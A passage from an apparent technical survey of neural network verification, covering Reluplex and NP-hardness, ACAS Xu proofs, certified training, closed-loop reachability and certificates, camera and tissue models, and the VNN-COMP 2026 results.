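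Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that even a cleverer algorithm is very unlikely to avoid the exponential growth altogether. They claimed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network meets one set of linear conditions while the network's output meets another. This means that the problem belongs to the class NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. For a problem in NP, whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in NP, and most computer scientists believe that there is none.

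To show the hardness, Katz and colleagues translated a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for every letter so that all the clauses hold. The network has one input per letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not C" becomes $1 - C$, and a clause with terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ becomes

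$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big)$$

This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network outputs the sum of these values over all the clauses. With $n$ clauses, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some choice of zeros and ones makes the output $n$. An algorithm that could always answer questions about networks quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

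The original proof had errors, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired. One concerned the inputs. A network accepts 0.5 as readily as 0 or 1, so the translation has to exclude values in between. Katz and colleagues had added a few ReLUs to each input for this purpose, but the condition they imposed holds for every input from 0 to 1 and so excludes nothing. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with the condition

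$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$$

which holds only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The left-hand side is the V-shaped function of the first example, shifted sideways and down.

The other error concerned the evidence for a "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues proposed using the input itself, but didn't show that a suitable input with a manageable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, because fixing that pattern leaves only a linear problem. Their proof establishes the original claim, which they never doubted. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one layer and one output, so engineers can't avoid this difficulty by using a shallow network. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies the missing limit on the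 number of digits in the input and extends the hardness result to networks that contain only ReLUs.

The result is about finding a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. Proving that none exists is the opposite question, and nobody knows a form of evidence for it that is always short. In practice, a proof may consist of a million settled cases.

NP-completeness describes the worst case over all possible networks and properties, so it does not imply that every instance is hard. The worst case includes networks built to encode logic puzzles, which training is not intended to produce. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, yet chip makers routinely use satisfiability solvers to check circuits, so worst-case hardness alone does not rule out practical use.

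Sälzer and Lange prove that if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit $n$, a computer can answer the verification question in polynomial time. But this treats $2^n$ as a constant, and for 300 ReLUs that constant is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Engineers can't predict from complexity theory alone whether a proof about their docking policy will take a minute or a century, so they have to run the verifier to find out.

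### ACAS Xu: 300 ReLUs in practice

The first realistic trial came from aviation. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, tells the aircraft when to turn. It used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified flight hardware had enough memory. As an experiment, researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table using less than 3 megabytes in total.

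The table has seven inputs. Two of them, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, select one of 45 networks. The chosen network takes the other five: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and it scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Kuper and colleagues report that the developers divided the task among many small networks because of hardware constraints, and that this happened to make verification easier.

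Katz and colleagues at Stanford University built Reluplex to verify these networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, and postpones splitting. During the search, the input and output of a ReLU may temporarily disagree, and the algorithm adjusts one or the other. It splits the problem into an "on" and an "off" case only after five such adjustments to the same ReLU. It also tightens the bounds as it goes. The researchers often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off.

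The Reluplex paper first compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple problems that all had solutions, with a four-hour limit. Two SMT solvers solved none of them, and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation tool, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. According to its logs, the three it solved needed no case splits and the others did. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one.

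Ten more demanding properties took much longer. Half of them appear here:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 hours |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
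| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| With large vertical separation, after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

For the property in the first row, the 41 proofs took about 1.5 million splits, or some 37,000 per network, which is negligible beside $2^{300}$. The counterexample in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

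Another property failed on 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is far away and slow. The networks violated it because they are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The verifier's results were correct, but the property ruled out behaviour that the researchers later judged acceptable.

In these experiments, proof time also depended strongly on the width of the input range. Katz and colleagues tested whether one network's advice could change if every input moved by up to a given amount from a chosen point. At one such point, the proof took 6 seconds for a maximum change of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, for 0.1. Widening the range tenfold made the proof take more than 2,000 times as long.

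These proofs are open-loop, so none shows that aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic for speed. The researchers monitored the rounding errors but acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

Later verifiers are far faster on the same networks. *ModelVerification.jl* (Wei, Marzari and colleagues, 2024) compared four of them on the property in the table's first row, for all 45 networks. Their average times ranged from 3.34 to 13.60 seconds, whereas Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours for each of the 41 networks it finished. Part of the difference comes from newer hardware. ACAS Xu has also become a standard benchmark, so developers have had years to tune their tools to it, and other networks may not benefit as much. Even so, proofs about a single step were already feasible in 2017 for a network with 300 ReLUs and five inputs,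 and computation is no longer a serious obstacle to them. For a policy of about this size, computing time is a weak explanation for the lack of such a proof.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Engineers can also make verification easier by changing the network. Kuper and colleagues found in early experiments that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier for their solver than networks with a few wide ones. They also reported that verification had scaled much better for ReLUs than for smoothly curved functions such as the sigmoid. Smaller networks are even easier to verify, though they may be less accurate.

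Certified training goes further and makes the verifier's bounds part of the training. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on each example. Certified training reduces the largest error that could occur anywhere in a small range around the example. Nobody can compute this worst case exactly at every training step, so researchers approximate it from two sides. An attack, which is a search for a harmful change to the input, gives an error that really occurs, so the worst case is at least as bad. Interval bounds give an error that the network can't exceed. Many recent methods mix the two:

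$$\text{training error} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{error under attack} \;+\; \alpha\cdot\text{interval bound on the error}$$

A larger $\alpha$ usually makes the network easier to verify but less accurate. Training with loose interval bounds works better than training with tighter relaxations. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to tighter bounds making the training objective less smooth and harder to optimise.

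Their own method, AD-CERT, first trains a "teacher" network only against attacks. A second network of the same design then learns to give the teacher's answers even under attack, while the interval term keeps the second network's bounds narrow. They tested it on standard sets of small images. In the table, "proved" is the share of test images for which a complete verifier showed that the network gives the right label and keeps it under any change up to the stated size. A size of 2/255 means each colour value may shift by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

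| Images and size of change | Teacher's accuracy | AD-CERT accuracy | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.1 of the full scale | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10), 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10), 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| Photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet), 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

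Melis and colleagues put the proved share for the teachers at about zero, but they tested only ten images per teacher, and the verifier settled none of them within 1,000 seconds. By the calculation used earlier for trials, ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true share of up to 26%. These failures also don't show that the teachers are fragile. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a strong set of attacks left 72.41% of the teacher's answers correct, compared with 68.39% for the AD-CERT network. The teacher may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can prove its robustness in a reasonable time. The AD-CERT network gives up some accuracy to make proofs feasible, which doesn't necessarily make its behaviour safer.

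Progress on this trade-off has been uneven. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned several methods under equal conditions. The newer methods are clearly better for small changes to the image, but the gain is modest for the larger changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. There, the 2019 approach of training with plain interval bounds reached a proved share of 35.35% with an accuracy of 50.98%, while a 2024 method reached 35.27% with an accuracy of 54.18%. Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of choosing training settings on the same test images used to report results. When they chose the settings on separate images, the results were nearly always worse, so published figures in this field are probably somewhat too high.

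Training and verifying these networks also takes considerable computation. Early interval training had to widen the range gradually over hundreds of passes through the data to remain stable. AD-CERT requires training a teacher first, then calculating both an attack and interval bounds for the second network. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 and 1,585 hours to run verification on the best CIFAR-10 networks from two training methods at 2/255. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 and 227 hours and barely affected the comparison between the methods, which suggests that most of the extra time went on images that the verifier would not have settled under either limit.

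For a perception network in surgery, the loss of accuracy is probably the greater deterrent. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the share of wrong labels on unaltered images rises from about 11% to 21%. A hospital would have little reason to accept nearly twice as many mistakes on unaltered images in return for a guarantee about tiny changes in brightness, especially when blood or smoke can alter the picture far more. The loss may be much smaller for a policy with a handful of inputs, as it is for handwritten digits (0.2 percentage points). But all these figures come from image classifiers, and a policy's accuracy isn't a share of correct labels. Its developers would have to measure how much worse it retracts tissue or docks after such training, and repeat their earlier trials.

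## Theory: from one decision to a whole motion

A machine can crash even if every proof about its network's individual outputs holds. ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, is an example. Katz and colleagues had proved for 42 of its networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested whether an aircraft that follows the advice stays clear of the intruder. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight. Their program found, usually within a minute, encounters in which the two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 m) at the same altitude. In one, the aircraft was already leaving the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

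A turn may be reasonable for the situation at that second, but a sequence of such turns can still lead to a near-collision, because the networks give new advice every second and each turn changes the situation for the next. Random simulations produced few of these failures. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters when both aircraft flew at the same altitude. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average fell to 0.07, or one in about 21 million encounters.

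### What a closed-loop proof has to include

Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, point out that closed-loop requirements usually concern the state of the machine, so a proof needs more than the network. It needs five ingredients, and Bak and Tran's analysis has a definite choice for each:

| Ingredient | Choice for ACAS Xu |
|---|---|
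| The network | All 45 networks, with the rules for switching between them |
| A model of the machine | Constant speed, and turns at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second |
| A model of the sensor | None beyond rounding: apart from that, the networks receive the true distance, angles and speeds |
| The starting states | Any position beyond 60,760 feet (18.5 km), at any speed in the design range |
| The time horizon | No fixed limit: the search runs backwards from each collision until it reaches a starting state or runs out of earlier states |

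These assumptions are generous, as Bak and Tran acknowledge, and a real system would also have to handle noisy sensors, slow pilots and intruders that turn. But if a system fails even under ideal conditions, better sensors won't fix the fault.

### How the error grows

Most closed-loop proofs work forwards from a given set of starting states to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get to. For most nonlinear systems nobody can compute this set exactly, so tools compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the motion is safe. If it does contain one, the system may be able to reach that state, or the state may be there only because the set was enlarged.

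A one-line system shows how fast the enlargement can grow. Let $x$ be the distance in millimetres of an instrument tip from its target, anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the policy correct half of the error at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - u_t, \qquad u_t = 0.5\,x_t$$

The true range halves at every step, so after ten steps the tip is within about 0.001 mm of the target. A tool might correctly compute the range of $u$ as −0.5 to 0.5, but then subtract it from the range of $x$ as if the two were unrelated, which gives −1.5 to 1.5. The tip could reach 1.5 only if the policy output −0.5 at $x = 1$, where it actually outputs 0.5. The tool starts the next step from this wider range and makes the same mistake, so its bounds grow by a factor of 1.5 each time and reach about 58 mm after ten steps.

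All of the error here comes from treating the state $x$ and the action $u$ as independent. A better open-loop verifier wouldn't reduce it, because the range of $u$ was already exact at every step for the range of $x$ that the tool supplied. Splitting the starting range into pieces does help, but each piece still widens by a factor of 1.5 per step, so the tool needs 58 pieces to show that the tip stays within 1 mm after ten steps and over 3,300 for twenty. A spacecraft's position and velocity take six numbers, and splitting the range of each into 58 pieces would make 38 billion boxes.

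The number of steps matters as much as the length of the motion. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed how many cells guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway:

| Steering updates per second | Share of cells verified as safe |
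|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

The real aircraft probably steers no worse at 100 updates per second, since frequent updates normally improve control. But the tool rounds each result outwards to whole cells, so even a small overlap with the next cell counts as reaching all of it. It does this a hundred times a second, although at 5 m/s the aircraft moves at most 5 cm between updates and a cell is about 16 cm wide or more. This is a problem for robots and spacecraft, because their designers choose the update rate to get good control and would have to lower it for the proof.

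ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the network in each cell with a linear formula plus a margin of error, and treating the steering as continuous. This brought the share back to 84%. However, the margins also need to be proven, and for around 80% of the cells the verifiers ran out of time (with limits of up to 12 hours) or crashed. The verifiers also refuted a few margins. After widening all the margins by 10%, the researchers got 83% with similar gaps in the checks, so the result is promising but not yet proven.

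### Sets that keep state and action linked

The remedy is to carry $x$ through the calculation as a symbol. If $u$ is $0.5x$, then $x - u$ is $0.5x$, and the error disappears. A real network isn't a single linear formula, so some error remains. Suppose the policy computes its output with two ReLUs:

$$u = 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

This equals $0.5x$, but a tool must derive this. If $x$ lies between $-r$ and $r$, the tool can replace each ReLU with a sloping strip that contains its graph, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ lies within $r/4$ of $0.5z + r/4$. Substituting both strips gives $u = 0.5x \pm r/4$. The next state is then also $0.5x \pm r/4$, which lies between $-0.75r$ and $0.75r$, so the bounds now shrink at every step.

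A set of this kind is called a zonotope. Each point in it is the centre plus a sum of terms, each a fixed vector times a factor that ranges freely from −1 to 1. The state and action share factors, which preserves the link between them. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) also allows powers and products of the factors, so the set can have curved sides. Its quadratic formula replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $(z+r)^2/4r$, which is too high by at most $r/4$. In the example, the squares cancel, leaving $u = 0.5x \pm r/8$.

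| How the tool bounds the action | Range after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate interval | ±1.5 | ±7.6 | ±58 |
| Zonotope | ±0.75 | ±0.24 | ±0.056 |
| Polynomial zonotope | ±0.625 | ±0.095 | ±0.009 |
| Exact | ±0.5 | ±0.031 | ±0.001 |

However, the description of the set keeps getting longer. Each undecided ReLU adds an error term at every step, so a policy with 300 of them could add 30,000 terms in a hundred steps. Quadratic formulas also add products of terms, so a set with 100 linked terms has more than 5,000 after one layer that uses them. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore advise merging terms regularly in deep networks, which shortens the description but enlarges the set.

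Other representations also have drawbacks. Taylor models, which *ReachNN* (2019) defines as a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error, require a differentiable function, and a ReLU is not differentiable at its corner. Exact methods split the set wherever a ReLU changes state. As in branch and bound, every undecided ReLU can double the number of pieces, and here each piece may split again at the next step. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) gives an exact method despite this growth, and an approximate version that requires less computation for larger networks. Some early exact tools merged the pieces into one convex set after each step, which brought back much of the error they had avoided.

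For small systems, the better representations are fast. Kochdumper and colleagues report 7 seconds for an aircraft model with 12 state variables and a network with three layers of 100 ReLUs. An older tool took 29 seconds, and another failed. On a benchmark with four state variables and a sigmoid network, their method took 1 second and the slowest of the other methods took 3.7 hours, although the other methods' times come from earlier publications and probably from other computers. Twelve variables are enough to describe one rigid spacecraft (position, velocity, attitude and rate of rotation). The width of the starting set is a more serious limit than the number of variables. According to Bak and Tran, forward methods had handled ACAS Xu only for particular scenarios with small sets of starting states.

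Bak and Tran avoided computing bounds on the network by changing the system. Their modified system rounds the state to the nearest point on a grid before each decision. The network then behaves like a large lookup table, and the proof only requires running it at every relevant grid point. This works for a network of any size or type, provided it has few inputs. For aircraft speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes by checking 3.7 million cases. The guarantee doesn't apply to the original networks, so an operator would have to fly the rounded version and accept slightly worse control.

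### Certificates: a proof without a time horizon

A reachable-set proof usually covers a fixed period. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that these periods tend to be seconds rather than minutes or hours, whereas a car's cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is. The same applies to a satellite that inspects another for days.

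A certificate removes the horizon. It is a function of the state whose checked conditions imply that the system stays safe or reaches its goal. For safety, engineers look for a barrier function $B$. With $I$ for the starting states, $D$ for the dangerous ones, and $F$ and $u$ for the physics and the policy as before, the conditions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
x \in I &\;\Rightarrow\; B(x) \le 0\\
x \in D &\;\Rightarrow\; B(x) > 0\\
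B(x) \le 0 &\;\Rightarrow\; B\big(F(x, u(x))\big) \le 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The system starts in a state where $B$ is at most zero, no step takes it from such a state to one where $B$ is positive, and $B$ is positive in every dangerous state. By induction, the system never reaches a dangerous state, however long it runs. For continuous motion, a condition on the rate of change of $B$ replaces the condition on each step.

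In the instrument-tip example, if every state beyond 1 mm is dangerous, we can take $B(x) = |x| - 1$. The only nontrivial condition is that a tip within 1 mm stays within 1 mm after one step. Even the crude interval method can prove this by splitting the range into two pieces. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $u$ lies between 0 and 0.5, so $x - u$ lies between −0.5 and 1. The case for $x$ between −1 and 0 is symmetrical. This proves safety for all time, whereas the same method needed 58 pieces for ten steps.

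To show that the system reaches its goal $x^*$, engineers use a Lyapunov function $V$, which behaves like a height above the goal:

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; V\big(F(x,u(x))\big) < V(x) \;\text{ for every other } x$$

If $V$ and the system's motion are continuous and the state can't leave a bounded region in which these conditions hold, the state must approach the goal. In the example, $V(x) = x^2$ works because each step reduces $V$ to a quarter of its previous value. But near the goal the decrease is tiny (less than a millionth at $x = 0.001$), and a verifier with slightly loose bounds can't confirm it. So engineers often exclude a small region around the goal and prove only that the system reaches that region.

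Finding the function is the difficult part. For a rigid body under a simple control law, engineers can often derive one from its energy, but a trained policy offers no such starting point. Researchers therefore train a second network to serve as the certificate, in a cycle:

1. They train it on sampled states, with a penalty wherever a condition fails.
2. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole range of states, with the certificate, the policy and the physics combined.
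3. If the verifier proves them all, the certificate is valid and the work is finished.
4. If it finds a counterexample, they add that state to the samples and train again.

The cycle is not guaranteed to end. Retraining changes the certificate everywhere, so a correction in one place can cause a violation in another, and there are infinitely many states where this can happen. The certificate network may also be too small to represent any valid function, or the policy may be unsafe, in which case no valid function exists. Or the verifier may run out of time without an answer. Even after fifty rounds, engineers can't easily tell which of these is the cause. They can retrain the policy along with the certificate, which makes a certificate easier to find, but they then have to repeat any earlier tests of the policy.

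*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that FOSSIL, a tool that works in such cycles, often needs many of them, each with up to 1,000 passes through the training data. The paper's method trains on whole sets of states instead of sampled points, so the certificate is valid as soon as training converges, without a separate check or repeated cycles. Training took only a few passes to converge on most of the paper's benchmarks. It may still fail to converge, in which case the researchers have no certificate.

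Teuber and colleagues judged in 2024 that verification of learned barrier certificates for continuous motion had not scaled beyond simple linear controllers. Their alternative starts from physics that people already understand. Engineers first prove, without any network, that a whole range of actions is safe in each state. This range is called a control envelope. A verifier then has to show only that the network's action always lies inside it, which is an open-loop property. For a spacecraft that approaches another in a straight line at speed $v$ from distance $p$, can brake at rate $b$ and chooses a new acceleration $a$ every $T$ seconds, a simple envelope is

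$$p - vT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}$$

as long as the craft is still approaching at the end of the interval. The left-hand side is the distance that remains at the next decision, and the right-hand side is the distance the craft then needs to stop. At 1 m/s with braking of 0.01 m/s², it needs 50 m.

The squares in this formula are a problem because most verifiers accept only linear requirements. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that splits such requirements into linear pieces without losing completeness, and used it to prove safety for unlimited time in some scenarios of a vertical collision-avoidance system. In other scenarios, the tool listed the regions where the networks fail. The approach seems well suited to docking, where the physics is simple and researchers have also trained a certificate. But it requires someone to define a safe envelope first, and nobody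 has one for a robot that pulls on living tissue.

### Cameras

All the methods so far assume that the policy receives the true state, or the state with a bounded error. A camera-based policy receives an image instead, and no known formula describes the images that a real camera could produce from a given position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a generative network trained to produce images similar to a set of examples. For the taxiing aircraft, this network takes the distance from the centre line, the heading, and two numbers that represent variation in the scene. If $G$ is the generator and $z$ the two extra numbers, the action becomes $u(G(x, z))$. The generator and the policy together form one ordinary network with four inputs, so a verifier can use the methods for state-based policies.

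This solves the problem of too many inputs but makes the network larger, because the verifier has to bound the generator's units as well as the policy's. The researchers therefore reduced the aircraft camera's colour images from 200 by 360 pixels (216,000 values) to 8 by 16 grey pixels (128 values). They also replaced the original generator with a smaller network trained to imitate it.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) tested the approach on an emergency braking system whose generator has 24 times as many outputs. The earlier method could not prove any state safe. The paper's method chains several steps of the control loop into one large network and bounds them together, so less error builds up between steps, and it verified some states. On the taxiing aircraft, the earlier method's final reachable set was 175% larger than the new method's.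 The braking system's generator still outputs only about 3,000 values (24 times 128), far fewer than a surgical camera produces.

The guarantee also holds only for images that the generator can produce. The 2021 paper checks its generator by measuring how far each training image lies from the nearest generated one. Even when this distance is small, almost no real image will match a generated one exactly, and small differences can greatly change a network's output. To cover real images, the proof would have to allow for some noise around every generated image. The paper leaves this to future work, and it would bring back an extra input for every pixel. The check also does not cover conditions missing from the training images, such as snow on the runway or smoke from a cauterised vessel during an operation.

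Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, similarly object that researchers have tested learned camera models only on samples, so they use the geometry of the camera instead. Their aircraft approaches a runway whose edges are two straight lines, and its position determines exactly where those lines fall in an ideal camera's image. Perspective involves division, which a ReLU network can't compute exactly, so they describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image. The rest of the camera model then becomes a ReLU network with weights they set by hand. This model is exact only for a simplified scene in which every pixel is black or white and the runway has no shadows or worn paint. A docking target with known markings might allow something similar, although sunlight and reflections would still need a model. The method doesn't suit an organ such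 as the liver, whose shape can't be described by two straight lines.

Sensors that measure distance are easier to describe, but verifying a system that uses them can still take a lot of computation. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) models a laser scanner on a robot among straight-sided obstacles. It divides the floor into regions within which every reading is a linear function of the robot's position. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of laser beams and obstacle corners, so the paper groups regions where possible.

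### Deforming tissue

The machine model $F$ includes soft tissue because a surgical robot's next situation depends on how the tissue responds. Simulators usually divide an organ into a mesh of small elements and calculate the forces between them. A modest mesh with 1,000 points has 6,000 state variables (3,000 for position and 3,000 for velocity), compared with 12 for the aircraft in Kochdumper and colleagues' largest example. The stiffness of each element varies between patients and with disease, and surgeons can't measure it everywhere beforehand. Cutting the tissue also changes the mesh, and therefore the equations.

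Engineers can leave the tissue out and prove something about the instrument alone, such as that its tip never crosses a fixed boundary. They can also treat the tissue's movement as a bounded disturbance. Suppose the tip moves at most 0.5 mm per step and no part of a vessel strays more than 2 mm from its place on the preoperative scan. If the tip starts more than 2.5 mm from that place, and the policy never moves it closer once it is within 2.5 mm, the tip always stays more than 2 mm away and can't touch the vessel. But the 2 mm is a measurement or a guess, and the vessel may move farther if the patient coughs. A margin wide enough for every patient might also stop the robot from doing the operation, since surgeons often have to work right next to a vessel. Some requirements can't be handled either way. Whether tissue tears, for example, depends on the tension inside it, which the instrument's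 position doesn't show.

More computing power would let engineers verify larger meshes and images, but they would still need evidence that the mesh behaves like the patient.

### From a requirement in words to one over inputs

Even with a good model, someone has to translate the requirement. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the distance between the terms people use and the numbers a network receives the embedding gap. A complete argument, in their account, needs three proofs. In a surgical robot, they might look like this:

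| What someone has to prove | Example |
|---|---|
| The network meets a requirement over its own inputs and outputs | If input 3 is between 0 and 0.04, output 2 is lower than output 1 |
| The network, with its inputs and outputs converted to physical terms, then meets a requirement in those terms | If the tip is within 2 mm of the vessel, the robot doesn't move it closer |
| The whole system then meets the requirement people care about | The robot doesn't cut the vessel |

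Neural-network verifiers prove the statement in the top row. Engineers usually argue for the other two by hand, and small mistakes there can invalidate the result. For example, the value 0.04 represents 2 mm if the network's developers scaled distances from 0–50 mm to 0–1. If they actually used 0–40 mm, it represents 1.6 mm, and the verified property does not cover a tip 1.8 mm from the vessel.

The input range can also include situations that can't occur. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no input stored as 0 or 1. To save computation, engineers often let the verifier consider every value in between, although 0.97 has no meaning. The tissue-retraction policy has a similar problem because its inputs include the tip's position, the target's position and the distance between them. If a verifier treats these as separate ranges, it also checks cases in which the distance contradicts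 the positions, and it may report one of these impossible cases as a counterexample. The relation between distance and position contains squares, so engineers can't state it as a linear condition.

Nobody can define the full set of realistic images, so researchers usually use a small region around each training image instead, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. Many proofs about perception networks therefore concern slight changes in brightness, both because wider ranges are harder to verify and because researchers can write this requirement down, even if it is not the one a surgeon or a mission needs.

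The languages for writing requirements offer little help. VNN-LIB, the standard format, can refer to only one network at a time, and a robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The format has no formally defined meaning, so engineers can't easily check that their file expresses what they intended. Cordeiro and colleagues know of only one language, Vehicle, that lets people state a requirement in physical terms together with the conversion and then generates the verifier's version automatically. Several of these researchers work on Vehicle or related tools, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but readers can easily confirm the gap from the examples.

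The network that the verifier checks also differs from the one that runs on the machine. Developers first convert the network to a standard file format, largely by hand, and most verifiers then model its calculations with exact real numbers. The machine uses rounded arithmetic, and different processors may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found inputs for which a property proved over the real numbers fails in rounded arithmetic.

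## Competitions: what current verifiers solve within a time limit

Developers often test a new verifier on networks they chose themselves, so their published times are a poor guide to what an engineer could expect. The organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition held since 2020, run every tool on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of July 2026, when 13 tools took part.

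### The rules

Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, and the time limits within a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. Every team picks one of three cloud machines that cost the same to rent. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. The other three ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor.

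A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample, and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong verdict. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. They award no bonus for speed.

The penalty is heavy, but it doesn't rule out guessing. If a tool guesses and is right with probability $q$, it gains on average

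$$10q - 150(1-q)$$

points, which is positive whenever $q$ is above 0.9375. A tool can therefore improve its score with guesses that are wrong one time in twenty, a rate that no safety case could tolerate.

### What the tools solved

The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The limits add up to 132 hours, so a tool needs at most five and a half days on one machine to attempt everything. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it solved 3,164 instances, or 94%. That total flatters the tools somewhat, because almost a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of text classifiers with only 4,000 parameters (weights and constants), and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Its results on eight other benchmarks vary much more:

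| Benchmark | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cersyve, safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | about 90 s | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Collins RUL, remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | about 350 s | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| MetaRoom, object recognition by an indoor robot | 0.5–7.4 million | about 210 s | 93 | 6 | 1 |
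| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16, large photographs | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Many runs finish long before the limit. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds, excluding startup, to prove that the property holds in each of the first 45 ACAS Xu instances. α,β-CROWN found the first few counterexamples in under half a second.

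The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, the largest vision network in the competition, but left 77 of 200 instances unsolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. This is partly because transformers multiply computed values by one another and use smooth functions, so the problem doesn't split into linear cases as it does for ReLUs. The properties also differ, and some of those for VGGNet16 let only one pixel of a photograph change, which leaves most of the network's units fixed.

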